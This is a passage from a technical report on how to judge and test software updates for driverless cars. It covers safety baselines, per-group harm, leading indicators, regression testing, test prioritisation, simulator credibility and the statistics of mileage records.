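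Such a comparison needs a fair baseline. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest. They also describe a car that looks safer than the average vehicle because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older vehicles lack, even though its software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Deaths are also too rare to judge a release by. The US rate in 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, the 500 cars in the example would have one fatal accident in about 83 weeks, and version A has been in service for only 40.

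The previous version is often the most practical baseline for judging an update. Both versions drive the same kind of car on the same streets, so the comparison needs few adjustments. However, requiring the new version only to be no worse allows the old faults to remain, and small losses can accumulate over several releases. When the cars start driving in new conditions, such as snow, there is also no earlier record to compare against.

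These benchmarks work best together. Version A's performance can provide most of the numerical requirements for version B, while a careful human driver's performance provides a minimum that stays the same across releases. Specific dangerous behaviours need their own limits, regardless of average performance.

### How an average hides harm

Suppose version A has 40 serious incidents in 40 million miles: 10 at road works, two involving children and 28 of other kinds. Version B prevents all 10 at road works, but its retrained detector is slower to recognise small figures, and incidents involving children rise to six over the same distance. The total falls from 40 to 34, so version B would meet a requirement for 10% fewer incidents overall even though incidents involving children have tripled.

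Harm to wheelchair users is even easier to miss because the cars encounter so few of them. If the fleet passes a wheelchair user 200 times per million miles, and the share of dangerously close passes rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the fleet has less than one extra close pass per million miles. Counting close passes per encounter shows that the risk to each wheelchair user has become five times as high. In *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe*, the charity Cycling UK calls for improved safety for all road users and asks how a driverless car would respond to a disabled person riding a handcycle. A detector's training data may include very few handcycles.

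Koopman has made the fullest case against relying on net risk, meaning total harm with gains and losses added together. In his thought experiment, annual US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but everyone who dies is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding driverless car that ran a red light. He uses it to show that people care about who is harmed and how, as well as how many. Koopman and Widen take a less extreme example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which a vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The vehicle saves 900 lives on balance but may still be unacceptable.

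Koopman and Widen add that 40 years of safe driving do not excuse a driver in court for killing someone at a red light, and they see no reason to treat a computer driver more leniently. They also warn that crashes are less independent of each other when vehicles run identical software. One bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the operator could withdraw it, so a good average safety record from earlier releases is weak evidence that the next one is safe.

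The main counterargument is that people also die while a safer system is delayed. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argued in 2017 for deploying driverless cars once they are modestly safer than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Koopman replies that his thresholds are minimums, and that a car that meets them all need not wait for further improvement. This answers the charge of perfectionism, but it does not settle whether to deploy a release that narrowly misses one threshold and is far better on the others. With an update, the operator can sometimes avoid this choice by splitting the release or by keeping version B away from schools.

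Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025) argue in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that a developer needs to consider both totals, such as the crash rate, and individual events. A car with a low crash rate may still run stop signs, and good behaviour in a set of scenarios does not show how often the car will meet an untested one. Koopman would agree, since he keeps net risk as one of his thresholds.

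Koopman and Waymo differ over what should happen when a release fails one measure. Koopman considers a release unacceptable if it misses even one threshold. Waymo's managers weigh the results together, and no measure formally outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator rarely decides whether a release is deployed, though single events have blocked deployments.

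Weighing all the test results together makes it easier for a team with a deadline to excuse a bad one. But if every limit is a veto, so that missing any one blocks the release, many good versions will be blocked by chance. With 20 independent limits, each with a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good version, a good version has a 64% chance of being blocked. Vetoes therefore work best for a short list of serious behaviours that tests can check reliably.

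### Comparing the car with a model driver

To compare a driving system with a careful driver in simulation, engineers need a mathematical model of that driver. Waymo uses NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. Engineers simulate a conflict that another road user starts, such as a car pulling out, once with the driving system and once with NIEON. They compare whether each crashes and how severe the injuries would probably be. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo grades scenarios in groups and sets a minimum score for each group, which can keep good results with other vehicles from hiding bad results with cyclists.

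The 2021 UN regulation on automated lane keeping also uses driver models. For three types of motorway event, two models separate crashes that the system must avoid from those that nobody could reasonably prevent, according to the European Commission research centre's *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*.

A weakness of such models became prominent after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school at drop-off time and suffered a minor injury. According to Waymo, the impact would probably have been faster with a person at the wheel. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objected that NIEON starts to react only when the conflict is visible, whereas a careful driver would already have slowed down for the children, the crossing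 guard and the double-parked cars. He did not know whether the Waymo car had adapted its speed. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution.

An invented example shows how much the starting speed matters. A child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph, and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A model driver who takes one second to react hits the child at about 24 mph. Software that reacts in 0.3 seconds does much better than the model but still hits the child at about 4 mph. A person who had already slowed to 15 mph would stop with 2 metres to spare, even with the one-second reaction. A developer that uses a model driver should therefore also limit the car's speed in places where people may be hidden from view.

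### Safety performance indicators

Crashes are too rare to show quickly that an update has made driving worse, so engineers also track warning signs such as near misses and risky behaviour. These are called leading indicators, while crashes and injuries are lagging indicators because they record harm that has already happened. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, recommends using both kinds because a single measure based on crash statistics is not sufficient.

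UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, links such measures to the safety case. It defines a safety performance indicator as a measure with a threshold, tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the claim is that the cars keep a safe distance, the indicator might be the share of driving time spent less than one second behind another vehicle, with a threshold of 0.5%. If the fleet exceeds that threshold, the developer has evidence that the claim is false, even if no car has crashed.

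In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study of how well two such measures, distance headway and time-to-collision, identify danger. Distance headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead. Time-to-collision is that gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it by 5 metres per second has four seconds. The data came from SHRP 2, a US study that recorded people's everyday driving. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) describes how researchers searched the 34.5 million miles of SHRP 2 data with an algorithm that flagged harsh acceleration and swerves, then checked the events on video.

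The Commission's dataset contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance headway scored 0.883 and time-to-collision 0.832 in distinguishing crashes from normal driving. The score, called the area under the curve, is the chance that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1.

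Neither measure would work as a crash alarm, despite these good scores. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes and wrongly flags 20% of normal stretches produces about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it catches. The measures are more useful for comparing two versions over many miles, because a clear rise in short gaps should be explained before release.

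Also, the drivers in SHRP 2 were human, and software may crash in different ways. A driverless car that often brakes for no reason can keep a safe distance from the car in front and still be hit from behind, so an assessor of version B would also want an indicator for sudden braking. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to more datasets and to field data.

### Requirements for version B

The operator of the 500 cars can now write a short set of requirements with the developer. The table uses invented figures. In it, an encounter means a person who could enter the car's path comes within 30 metres of the car, and a late detection means the car recognises the person too late to stop without braking hard.

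| Measure | Version A | Limit for version B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents per million miles | 1.00 | 0.90 | 10% below A |
| Late detections per 1,000 encounters: adults on foot | 6 | 6.6 | 10% above A |
| Late detections: cyclists | 7 | 7.7 | 10% above A |
| Late detections: children | 8 | 8 | None |
| Late detections: road workers | 9 | 9 | None |
| Late detections: wheelchair users | 15 | 12 | 20% below A |

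The developer expects version B to have 0.75 incidents per million miles, so a limit of 0.90 leaves some room for error. No test fleet could drive far enough before release to measure the rate directly, so the developer has to predict it, as Waymo does, by combining collisions and near misses from the road with simulations of how they could have turned out.

For the detection limits, version B passes only if the upper end of its 95% confidence range, which allows for luck in the sample, is no higher than the limit. Without a margin, a version exactly as good as A would fail a limit about 19 times in 20. The limits for children and road workers have no margin, so version B must be measurably better than A at detecting them. The 10% margin for adults and cyclists makes it possible for an equally good version to pass, but it also tolerates slightly worse detection. Halving that margin would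 require about four times as many encounters.

The limit for wheelchair users is stricter than version A's result because a rule of "no worse than before" would allow the new version to keep the old detector's greatest weakness.

Some behaviours must never get worse, whatever happens to the averages. Version B must show each of the following in all 400 test runs, which vary the light, weather and traffic:

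- **Stopped school bus:** the car stays still until the stop arm has folded and the red lights have been off for two seconds.
- **Red light:** the car stops at least half a metre before the line.
- **Closed lane:** the car does not pass between cones, and stops or changes lane at least 10 metres before the first one.
- **Flooded road:** the car stops at least 10 metres before the water.
- **School at drop-off time:** the car slows to 15 mph at least 30 metres before the first parked vehicle.

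The required distances and times also include a margin for conditions that the test did not reproduce. For example, a car that stops exactly at the line in a test may cross it on a wet road. A failure on this list stops the release. If version B misses one of the limits in the table, the operator may still accept the road-works change with the old detector.

### Targets set after the results

All these limits lose their value if the team can adjust them after seeing the results. Suppose version A had four near misses with cyclists and six with pedestrians per million miles, and version B has six and three. Version B fails a limit for cyclists. But someone may then suggest a single category for "vulnerable road users", and version B passes because total near misses fell from 10 to nine. Grouping cyclists with pedestrians can be reasonable, so the change is easy to defend.

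Excluding crashes that were someone else's fault can have the same effect. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet that suffers twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, with the driver behind to blame every time. If the developer leaves these collisions out, the fleet's record looks clean. They recommend requiring the fleet to do better than human drivers both on crashes where its cars are at fault and on all crashes combined.

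Extending a failed test can amount to changing the requirement. In the emergency-braking example, a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of driving 6 million miles without a false braking. Suppose it has one, and the team extends the test to 9.5 million miles, the distance it would have needed if it had planned from the start to allow one event. After a second event, the team extends the test to 12.6 million miles and allows two. Each rule would be sound if the team had chosen it beforehand, but trying them in turn raises the system's chance of passing to about 9%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test of this kind. A team that wants to check the results along the way can use a sequential test, which sets its pass marks in advance to account for the repeated checks.

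Favarò and colleagues report that Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle, in a process separate from the release decision. For studies of cars already in service, Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, recommend publishing benchmarks in advance and justifying the study period. Otherwise a company could choose an end date that leaves out a bad month.

Test runs sometimes show that the target itself is wrong. For example, stopping 10 metres before the first cone might leave the car blocking a junction. The team should then record the old result as a failure, explain the new limit to someone with no stake in the release date, and test version B again with scenarios it has not yet driven.

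## Choosing and running the tests for a changed system

Once the operator and developer have agreed on the limits for version B, engineers test it in stages, starting with the cheapest and safest. They usually begin with component checks and replays of recorded drives, go on to simulated scenarios and a closed track, and finish with supervised driving on public roads. Testing in this order gives them a chance to find a fault after a few hours of computer time, before it can injure someone on a public road.

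### From component checks to the road

A component check tests one changed part by itself. Engineers run version B's detector on labelled images and count how many people and cones it finds. They also run it on the car's own computer with simulated camera images as input (hardware-in-the-loop testing), which would reveal an extra 40 milliseconds of processing time. But component checks don't show how the rest of the car will respond. Li and colleagues tested a replacement perception model that labelled road scenes almost as well as the original, yet the car using it completed only about half its route.

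Engineers next replay recorded drives, as they did in the change impact analysis to find moments when the two versions decide differently. The EU rules on EUR-Lex call this open-loop testing because the recorded scene does not respond to the software's actions. Suppose version A passed a cyclist at 25 mph, and version B decides to brake when it receives the same recording. The recording continues at 25 mph, so within a second or two it shows a view that the braking car would never have had. Replay therefore cannot show what would have happened after version B braked. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, cites evidence that tests on fixed inputs and tests in which the system actually drives can identify different situations as causing failures.

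Closed-loop simulation solves this problem because the simulated road users and sensor data change with the car's actions. Engineers can see whether a mistake leads to a collision or a safe stop, then repeat the scenario with variations. They can place a stopped school bus on a hill, behind a parked lorry or in low sun, for example, and run hundreds of versions overnight. Such a test could have exposed Waymo's school-bus fault if the simulated bus had stayed in place long enough for the car to treat itself as an obstruction.

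A simulation includes only the conditions its developers thought to model. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation can show how a system copes with known causes of trouble but is less suited to showing that it will withstand unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

Closed-track tests add real brakes, tyres and sensors. EU type approval cannot be based on simulation alone, and the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. On the track, these include a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h, and an obstacle that becomes visible only when the vehicle ahead swerves around it. In another test, the car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. This would catch a retrained detector that had become too cautious.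 But track tests are slow to set up, and a camera or radar may register a dummy differently from a person.

In supervised road driving, a trained person sits in the car, ready to take over. The EU rules include road works among the tests for public roads, so version B's new behaviour would have to work there too. Road driving can also produce situations that nobody planned, but *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that it covers rare incidents in complex situations poorly. Over 50,000 miles, version B's test cars would have a 95% chance of no serious incident if their incident rate were the same as version A's, and a 90% chance if it were twice as high. After a takeover, engineers have to simulate the next few seconds to find out whether the car would have hit anything on its own.

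### When the average improves but some cases get worse

In regression testing, engineers repeat the tests that the old version passed. With hand-written code, they can reasonably expect every test to pass again unless they meant to change the result. A retrained network almost always fails some cases that the old version got right, while getting others right for the first time, so engineers have to compare the two versions case by case.

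In this invented example, the old and new detectors each examine the same 10,000 images, and each image shows one person.

| | New detector finds the person | New detector misses the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old detector finds the person** | 9,250 | 150 | 9,400 |
| **Old detector misses the person** | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| **Total** | 9,550 | 450 | 10,000 |

The share of people found rises from 94% to 95.5%, but the new detector misses 150 people whom the old one found. Suppose 800 of the images show children. The new detector misses 50 children whom the old one found and finds 20 whom the old one missed. The success rate with children therefore falls from 92.5% to about 89%, even though the overall rate rises.

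Engineers can use McNemar's test to check whether the loss is due to chance. The test uses only the 70 images of children on which the detectors disagree. If both detectors were equally good with children, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The test needs fewer images than a comparison of two separate groups because both detectors are tested on the same images.

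The calculation assumes that the images are independent. If all 50 missed images came from one recording of three children at a crossing, engineers could learn little from them about children in general. They should therefore count separate encounters rather than video frames.

Not every regression makes the car less safe. Most driving systems track people over time, so a car may respond normally even if its detector misses a pedestrian in a single frame. A rule that allowed no regressions would block almost every retrained model. Engineers can instead rebuild the drives that contain the 150 regressions in closed-loop simulation and count the drives in which the car brakes too late. If there are 12, engineers need to explain those 12 before release.

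Training the new detector a second time with different random starting values also helps explain why it misses some children. If both versions miss the same children, the cause is probably in the training data or method, where the developer can look for it. If they miss different children, some of the misses are due to chance in training, and fixing individual images will do little good.

### Choosing tests when time is short

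There may not be enough time to run a full set of tests before a release. Engineers can then run the tests most likely to fail first (prioritisation) or run only some of the tests (selection).

Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, tried both methods on simulated cars with lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe gap. (CPSs are cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) The researchers simulated seven vehicles, from city cars to a pickup truck, in 22 scenarios, 12 of which copied real roads. Each test case put one vehicle in one scenario, with 133 cases for cruise control and 91 for lane keeping. A car failed if it came within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead or strayed more than one metre from the centre of its lane. The original software passed all 224 tests.

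The researchers then made five updates, two to cruise control and three to lane keeping. One cruise control update limited the system to 10% of its braking force, and the other cut the following distance from 20 to 10 metres and reduced the maximum deceleration. One lane keeping update limited the system to 10% of its steering capability, another made it plan seven steps ahead instead of 30, and the third reduced its measurement of upcoming bends to a tenth of the true value.

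Because car owners may install some updates and decline others, the original and updated functions can combine in 12 ways, 11 of them new. The paper gives 59 hours for a full run of the 224 tests. At that rate, testing all 11 new configurations would take about 649 hours, or 27 days. However, the paper also gives run times of 14.9 hours for the cruise-control tests and 9.5 hours for the lane-keeping tests, which would mean about 24 hours for a full run and about 270 hours for all 11 configurations. The 59 hours may instead be the total for testing the five updates. Even 649 hours of simulation would take less than a day if split across 30 computers, so choosing tests carefully matters more for larger test sets and for tests that need a real car.

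The researchers compared three ways of ordering the tests. Their own method, CRISP, orders tests by the margin by which the original software passed them, smallest first. For example, a car that never came closer than 25 metres to the vehicle ahead passed the 20-metre limit by 5 metres. An existing method, AP-DISC, starts with tests in which the output signals changed abruptly. The third method was random order, with results averaged over five attempts.

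The table shows the position of the first failing test under each method and the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), a score that is higher when failing tests come earlier. Each cell lists the values for CRISP, AP-DISC and random order, in that sequence.

| Update | Failing tests | Position of first failure | APFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker braking | 46 of 133 | 3 / 2 / 3.2 | 0.67 / 0.66 / 0.49 |
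| Shorter gap | 23 of 133 | 9 / 3 / 2.8 | 0.79 / 0.46 / 0.46 |
| Weaker steering | 33 of 91 | 1 / 1 / 4.8 | 0.68 / 0.66 / 0.46 |
| Shorter planning | 25 of 91 | 1 / 1 / 2.6 | 0.63 / 0.70 / 0.53 |
| Underestimated bends | 7 of 91 | 1 / 1 / 13.2 | 0.93 / 0.96 / 0.50 |
| Average | | 3.0 / 1.6 / 5.3 | 0.74 / 0.69 / 0.49 |

The formula for the score is

APFD = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

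where n is the number of tests, m is the number that fail, and p₁ to pₘ are the positions of the failing tests. A random order scores about 0.5. Even a perfect order scores only 0.83 for the weaker-braking update, because 46 failing tests cannot all come first.

If one failure is enough to send an update back, AP-DISC did best, needing 1.6 tests on average to find one. CRISP was better at revealing all the failures early in the test run, which helps engineers who want to see how far a fault extends before they repair it. Its advantage was modest, with an average effect size of 0.55 on a measure where 0.5 means no difference.

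CRISP can also skip tests. If all seven vehicles had similar margins in a scenario, it runs only the one with the smallest margin and assumes that the others would get the same result. At the loosest setting, CRISP saved an average of 3.3 hours per update and found 79% of the failures. It found all the failures from underestimated bends but missed 17 of the 25 from shorter planning, because vehicles that had behaved alike before the update no longer did afterwards. For cruise control, a stricter setting saved time without missing any failures. The reported savings are hard to explain, because the paper describes the loosest setting as running one vehicle in seven, which should save about 86% of the time, but reports savings of only 26% to 30%.

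The study's faults were also unusually easy to find, since each update caused between 8% and 36% of the relevant tests to fail. An update that has already passed a developer's earlier checks might fail only one test in several thousand. Some of the failures after the shorter-gap update may not be faults, because it deliberately lets the car follow more closely than the original 20-metre limit. The researchers tested each update separately, so they did not test the six configurations that combine a cruise-control update with a lane-keeping one.

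Bombarda and colleagues found that CRISP works best when tests that were close to failing before an update remain the most likely to fail after it. Neither function in their study was a learned model, which matters for version B because retraining a detector can break cases that the old one handled easily. Before August 2025, a Waymo car may have passed a test of waiting at a school bus with plenty of margin, and CRISP would then have put that test near the end of the test order.

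For version B, engineers should first test the behaviours that must never get worse, such as stopping for a school bus, whatever their earlier margins. They should next run the tests that the change impact analysis identifies, and then those with small margins. They should also keep some time for a random sample of the remaining tests, because the other selections depend on someone's idea of where the fault might be. If 300 tests chosen at random from this remaining group all pass, engineers can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the group would fail.

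### Whether to trust the simulator

Simulation saves time only if its results match what would happen on the road. A simulator can miss a real fault, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, or produce a failure that would not occur in reality, which they call a false alarm. They also cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

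Under the EU rules, a manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must show that the simulator is credible. The manufacturer first states what the simulator is for and what it leaves out. It then checks the code and the size of numerical errors, and varies the inputs slightly to find which ones affect the results most. It also compares the simulator with real measurements, such as how often the sensors detect an object or when the car begins to brake. Finally, it estimates the remaining uncertainty and adds a safety margin where necessary.

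Suppose engineers run the same 20 braking tests on a track and in simulation. The simulated car stops half a metre further from the dummy than the real car on average, and 1.2 metres further in the worst case. If the real car must stop at least 2 metres from the dummy, the engineers might require 3.2 metres in simulation. That margin covers only conditions similar to the 20 tests, so it would not be enough for an icy road.

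A simulator may be credible for one purpose and not for another. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, describes several kinds of check. The Neural NDE project compares simulated traffic with real traffic on crash rates, speeds, following distances and how often drivers give way, while RadSimReal compares object detection on synthetic and real radar data. Passing the traffic check would not show that simulated radar data are realistic. Only 61 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed reported measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, system behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

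An update to a system can make a simulator less credible for testing it, even if the simulator hasn't changed. Suppose the old detector finds 96% of pedestrians in real images and 95% in matching simulated ones, so the simulator slightly understates its performance. The new detector finds 97% in real images but 99% in simulated ones, perhaps because it has learned to use the unusually sharp outlines in simulated images. It therefore misses pedestrians three times as often in real images as in simulated ones. Testers who relied on the simulator would have false confidence in the new detector, although the simulator was adequate for testing the old one.

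If the developer replaces a sensor such as the camera, engineers have to update the simulated camera to match the new lens, position and image noise, then compare its output with real images again. The simulation of the brakes and tyres can usually stay as it was. The EU rules allow a manufacturer to carry over results from earlier credibility assessments, but it must keep every simulator version used for certification and trace each result to its version. These records help an assessor see which comparisons with reality still apply.

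Outsiders often find it hard to check a simulator's credibility. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying on self-reported information, especially when an outside supplier provides the model. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) presents a platform that combines physical and virtual testing and judges it highly credible after comparing its results with road-test data, but this is the developers' assessment of their own product. EU authorities may run physical tests of the complete simulation tool. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants in UN talks on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in vehicle rules have yet to agree on credibility levels, safety margins and the qualifications that authorities and technical services need.

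An assessor can check a simulation by choosing a few of the simulated tests, without consulting the developer, and repeating them on a track. The sample should include passes, failures and near misses, because repeating only the passes could show where the simulation wrongly predicted a pass but not where it wrongly predicted a failure.

### When tests stop being informative

A test set becomes less informative when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose a team trains 20 detectors that each find 90% of pedestrians on the road, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 92% by luck alone. If the team picks that detector and reports its score, it unintentionally overstates the detector's performance by about 2 percentage points. The same happens when engineers adjust a car's behaviour until it passes a familiar set of scenarios.

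The usual remedy is a held-back test, which the developer does not see beforehand. EU rules partly do this by letting the authority choose the combinations of speed, road curvature and obstacle position, and add scenarios from the car's operating domain. For automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) also has the authority set the pass marks. In April 2026, SAE proposed similar powers for the UN rules. SAE's *ADS* (2026) would let an assessor identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request further tests. Because the assessor would tell the manufacturer which situations these were, the tests would fill gaps in the evidence but would not be truly held back. A related SAE proposal describes confirmatory testing, in which the assessor verifies that the manufacturer's results are accurate.

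Held-back tests are expensive because they can't be reused indefinitely. If the assessor reports only that version B failed, the developer may not know what to repair. If the assessor reveals the scenario, the developer can fix the fault, but the next release needs a different test. One compromise is to reveal the failed scenarios, move them into the ordinary test set and replace them with new ones of similar difficulty, which means paying for new recordings, labels and track time.

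Scenarios also go out of date when a city's signs, cone layouts or scooters change, and even an up-to-date set reflects its designers' choices. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) found that four systems performed markedly differently on a public leaderboard than in situations chosen to be critical.

Developers can keep a test set current by adding a scenario after each incident. For the school-bus fault, the scenario should vary the position of the bus, the length of the stop and the surrounding traffic, because updated software can easily pass a copy of one event without fixing the general problem. Engineers should then check that the faulty August 2025 software fails the new scenario. If it passes, the scenario does not reproduce the fault.

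Each new scenario lengthens all later testing. At 400 runs per scenario, adding one scenario for each of 50 incidents would add 20,000 runs. The developer may want to retire old scenarios that every recent release has passed, but a later update could bring back one of the faults they test for. The developer could instead run these scenarios less often and restore the full number of runs whenever an update affects the function they test.

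Test results can also be misleading when the tested combination of versions differs from the one in use. If owners can accept or decline ten independent updates, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible configurations. Six carefully chosen configurations can test every pair of updates in all four states (both installed, neither installed, only the first installed, and only the second installed), but they could still miss a fault that occurs only when three particular updates are installed together.

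A fleet operator can avoid most of this by installing only complete releases and preventing each car from driving unless its software, map and settings match a tested combination. The same version records should identify the simulator, scenarios and pass marks behind each result. Allowing only tested combinations makes urgent repairs harder to deploy. If half the fleet still runs version A, the developer must either test the repair with both versions or keep some cars off the road until they have version B.

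### How a national scheme should revise its tests

A public approval scheme also has to update its tests, and a change to them affects every manufacturer. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, 2022), a report TRL prepared for the UK Department for Transport, proposes a six-step process for making such changes, drawn from other industries. The steps are to identify and plan the change, assess its effects, review it, test it, implement it, and monitor the result before closing the case.

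Perren gives the example of monitoring data showing that automated vehicles break more rules near zebra crossings than anywhere else. A regulator might respond by requiring more tests with pedestrians at crossings, but it should first find out whether the scheme has a gap or one manufacturer has failed to meet the existing requirements. Similar problems at several companies would point to a gap, although a problem at one company can justify a new test if others could foreseeably have it too.

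A named change owner then works out the costs and benefits. According to Perren, a new simulation scenario may require manufacturers to develop their vehicles further, revalidate all the other scenarios and take vehicles out of service in the meantime. Revalidation is necessary because, for instance, a software change that makes a car more cautious at crossings could make it brake suddenly elsewhere. Perren also warns that manufacturers may misunderstand a poorly specified scenario and produce vehicles that behave unsafely on the road.

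A change manager at the regulator reviews the proposal with a board that includes the approval authority and can invite manufacturers, researchers and groups such as cycling associations. The regulator can try a new performance test in simulation or with a few volunteer manufacturers. Changes to paperwork and audit procedures are harder to try on a small scale, so the regulator has to rely more on monitoring them after they take effect and be ready to reverse them.

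Perren would allow a lighter process for minor changes, though it would leave a less complete record of who decided what. For larger changes, Perren suggests giving manufacturers early notice and more time to adapt. Delay is a problem if the missing test concerns a serious hazard, but a regulator need not leave vehicles exposed to that hazard while the new test is being prepared. Perren's list of possible changes to the scheme includes restricting all automated vehicles under certain conditions.

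## How much the old version's record counts for the new one

Suppose version B has passed its simulation and track tests but lacks version A's record of 40 million miles of ordinary driving. Engineers would like to count some of that record in version B's favour. How much they can count depends mainly on how sure they are that the update did no harm.

### What a clean record proves

Statisticians usually model rare events such as serious incidents as a Poisson process. The model assumes that incidents happen at a constant average rate and that one incident makes another neither more nor less likely. If the rate is λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without an incident is

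P(no incidents) = e^(−λn)

A long clean record is improbable if the incident rate is high, so engineers who observe one can rule out high rates. If incidents occur at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n incident-free miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which engineers call the rule of three. The 6-million-mile target for false braking came from the same arithmetic.

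If test cars drive version B for 2 million miles without a serious incident, the upper bound on its incident rate is 1.5 per million miles. Version A's measured rate is 1 per million, so this result would not show that version B is as good. Showing that this way would take 3 million miles without a serious incident. The operator's cars average 2,000 miles a week each, so 20 test cars would need 75 weeks.

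Most good versions would fail a test that requires 3 million miles without an incident. A version exactly as good as A would average three incidents over that distance, with only a 5% chance of having none. If version B has 0.75 incidents per million miles, as the developer expects, its chance of passing is still only about 10%. A test that allows some incidents is fairer but much longer. For an 80% chance of showing that a rate of 0.75 is below 1, engineers need about 90 million miles, more than twice version A's whole record. Version A's rate is also an estimate, since 40 incidents in 40 million miles are consistent with any true rate from about 0.7 to 1.4 per million.

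The model's assumption that incidents are independent can also fail. The seven Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes on a single day in May 2026 were hardly independent incidents. When incidents come in clusters, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety, because the cars may not have met the conditions that set off a cluster. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops cautious estimates for assessors who doubt that test results are independent.

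### Deaths and the 275 million miles

Deaths are far rarer than serious incidents, so comparing death rates takes far more driving. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that to show with 95% confidence, from driving alone, that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

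The 500 cars in the example would take 275 weeks, or more than five years. If the developer released new software every four weeks, it would replace version B long before then. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the 100-car fleet.

Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly" in a mailing-list discussion. He calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked how to justify allowing large numbers of cars onto the roads, not whether cars already there have proved safe. This reply is even stronger for updates, because Jones's fleet would have to run the same version for 14 years to gather those miles on it.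 Strigini agrees that it is normally wrong to assume the car won't change, but he defends the calculation as a best case, useful for exposing claims that would fail even if nothing changed.

### Adding the old miles to the new

The simplest way to use version A's record is to add its incidents and miles to version B's. This assumes that the update left the incident rate unchanged, which is what the engineers are trying to test. Suppose version A had 40 incidents in 40 million miles and version B has four in 2 million test miles, twice the rate. Together they have 44 incidents in 42 million miles, or 1.05 per million, so combining the records hides almost all of the apparent increase.

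At the other extreme, an assessor can disregard the old version's record. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They think it is reasonable to object that this is too strict, since small changes seldom ruin a system's reliability. Other guidelines accept old evidence under the name "proven in use", but Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) points out in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* that they do not specify how much weight it deserves, which can lead to over-optimism.

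Giving version A's record partial weight may be a sensible compromise, but the engineers need to justify the weight they choose, because the calculation doesn't determine it. Suppose they count each of version A's miles as a tenth of a mile, and version B has driven 2 million miles without an incident. Version A then contributes 4 million miles and four incidents, and the upper bound on the combined rate is about 1.5 incidents per million miles, no better than the bound from version B's miles alone. At full weight, the bound is 1.24.

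### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more common than incidents. If version A has 50 near misses for every serious incident, 2 million miles on a similar version would produce about 100 near misses, enough to estimate their rate to within about 20%.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, similarly argued for counting crashes instead of deaths. He estimated from Kalra and Paddock's graph that 1 million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, could show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would also have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

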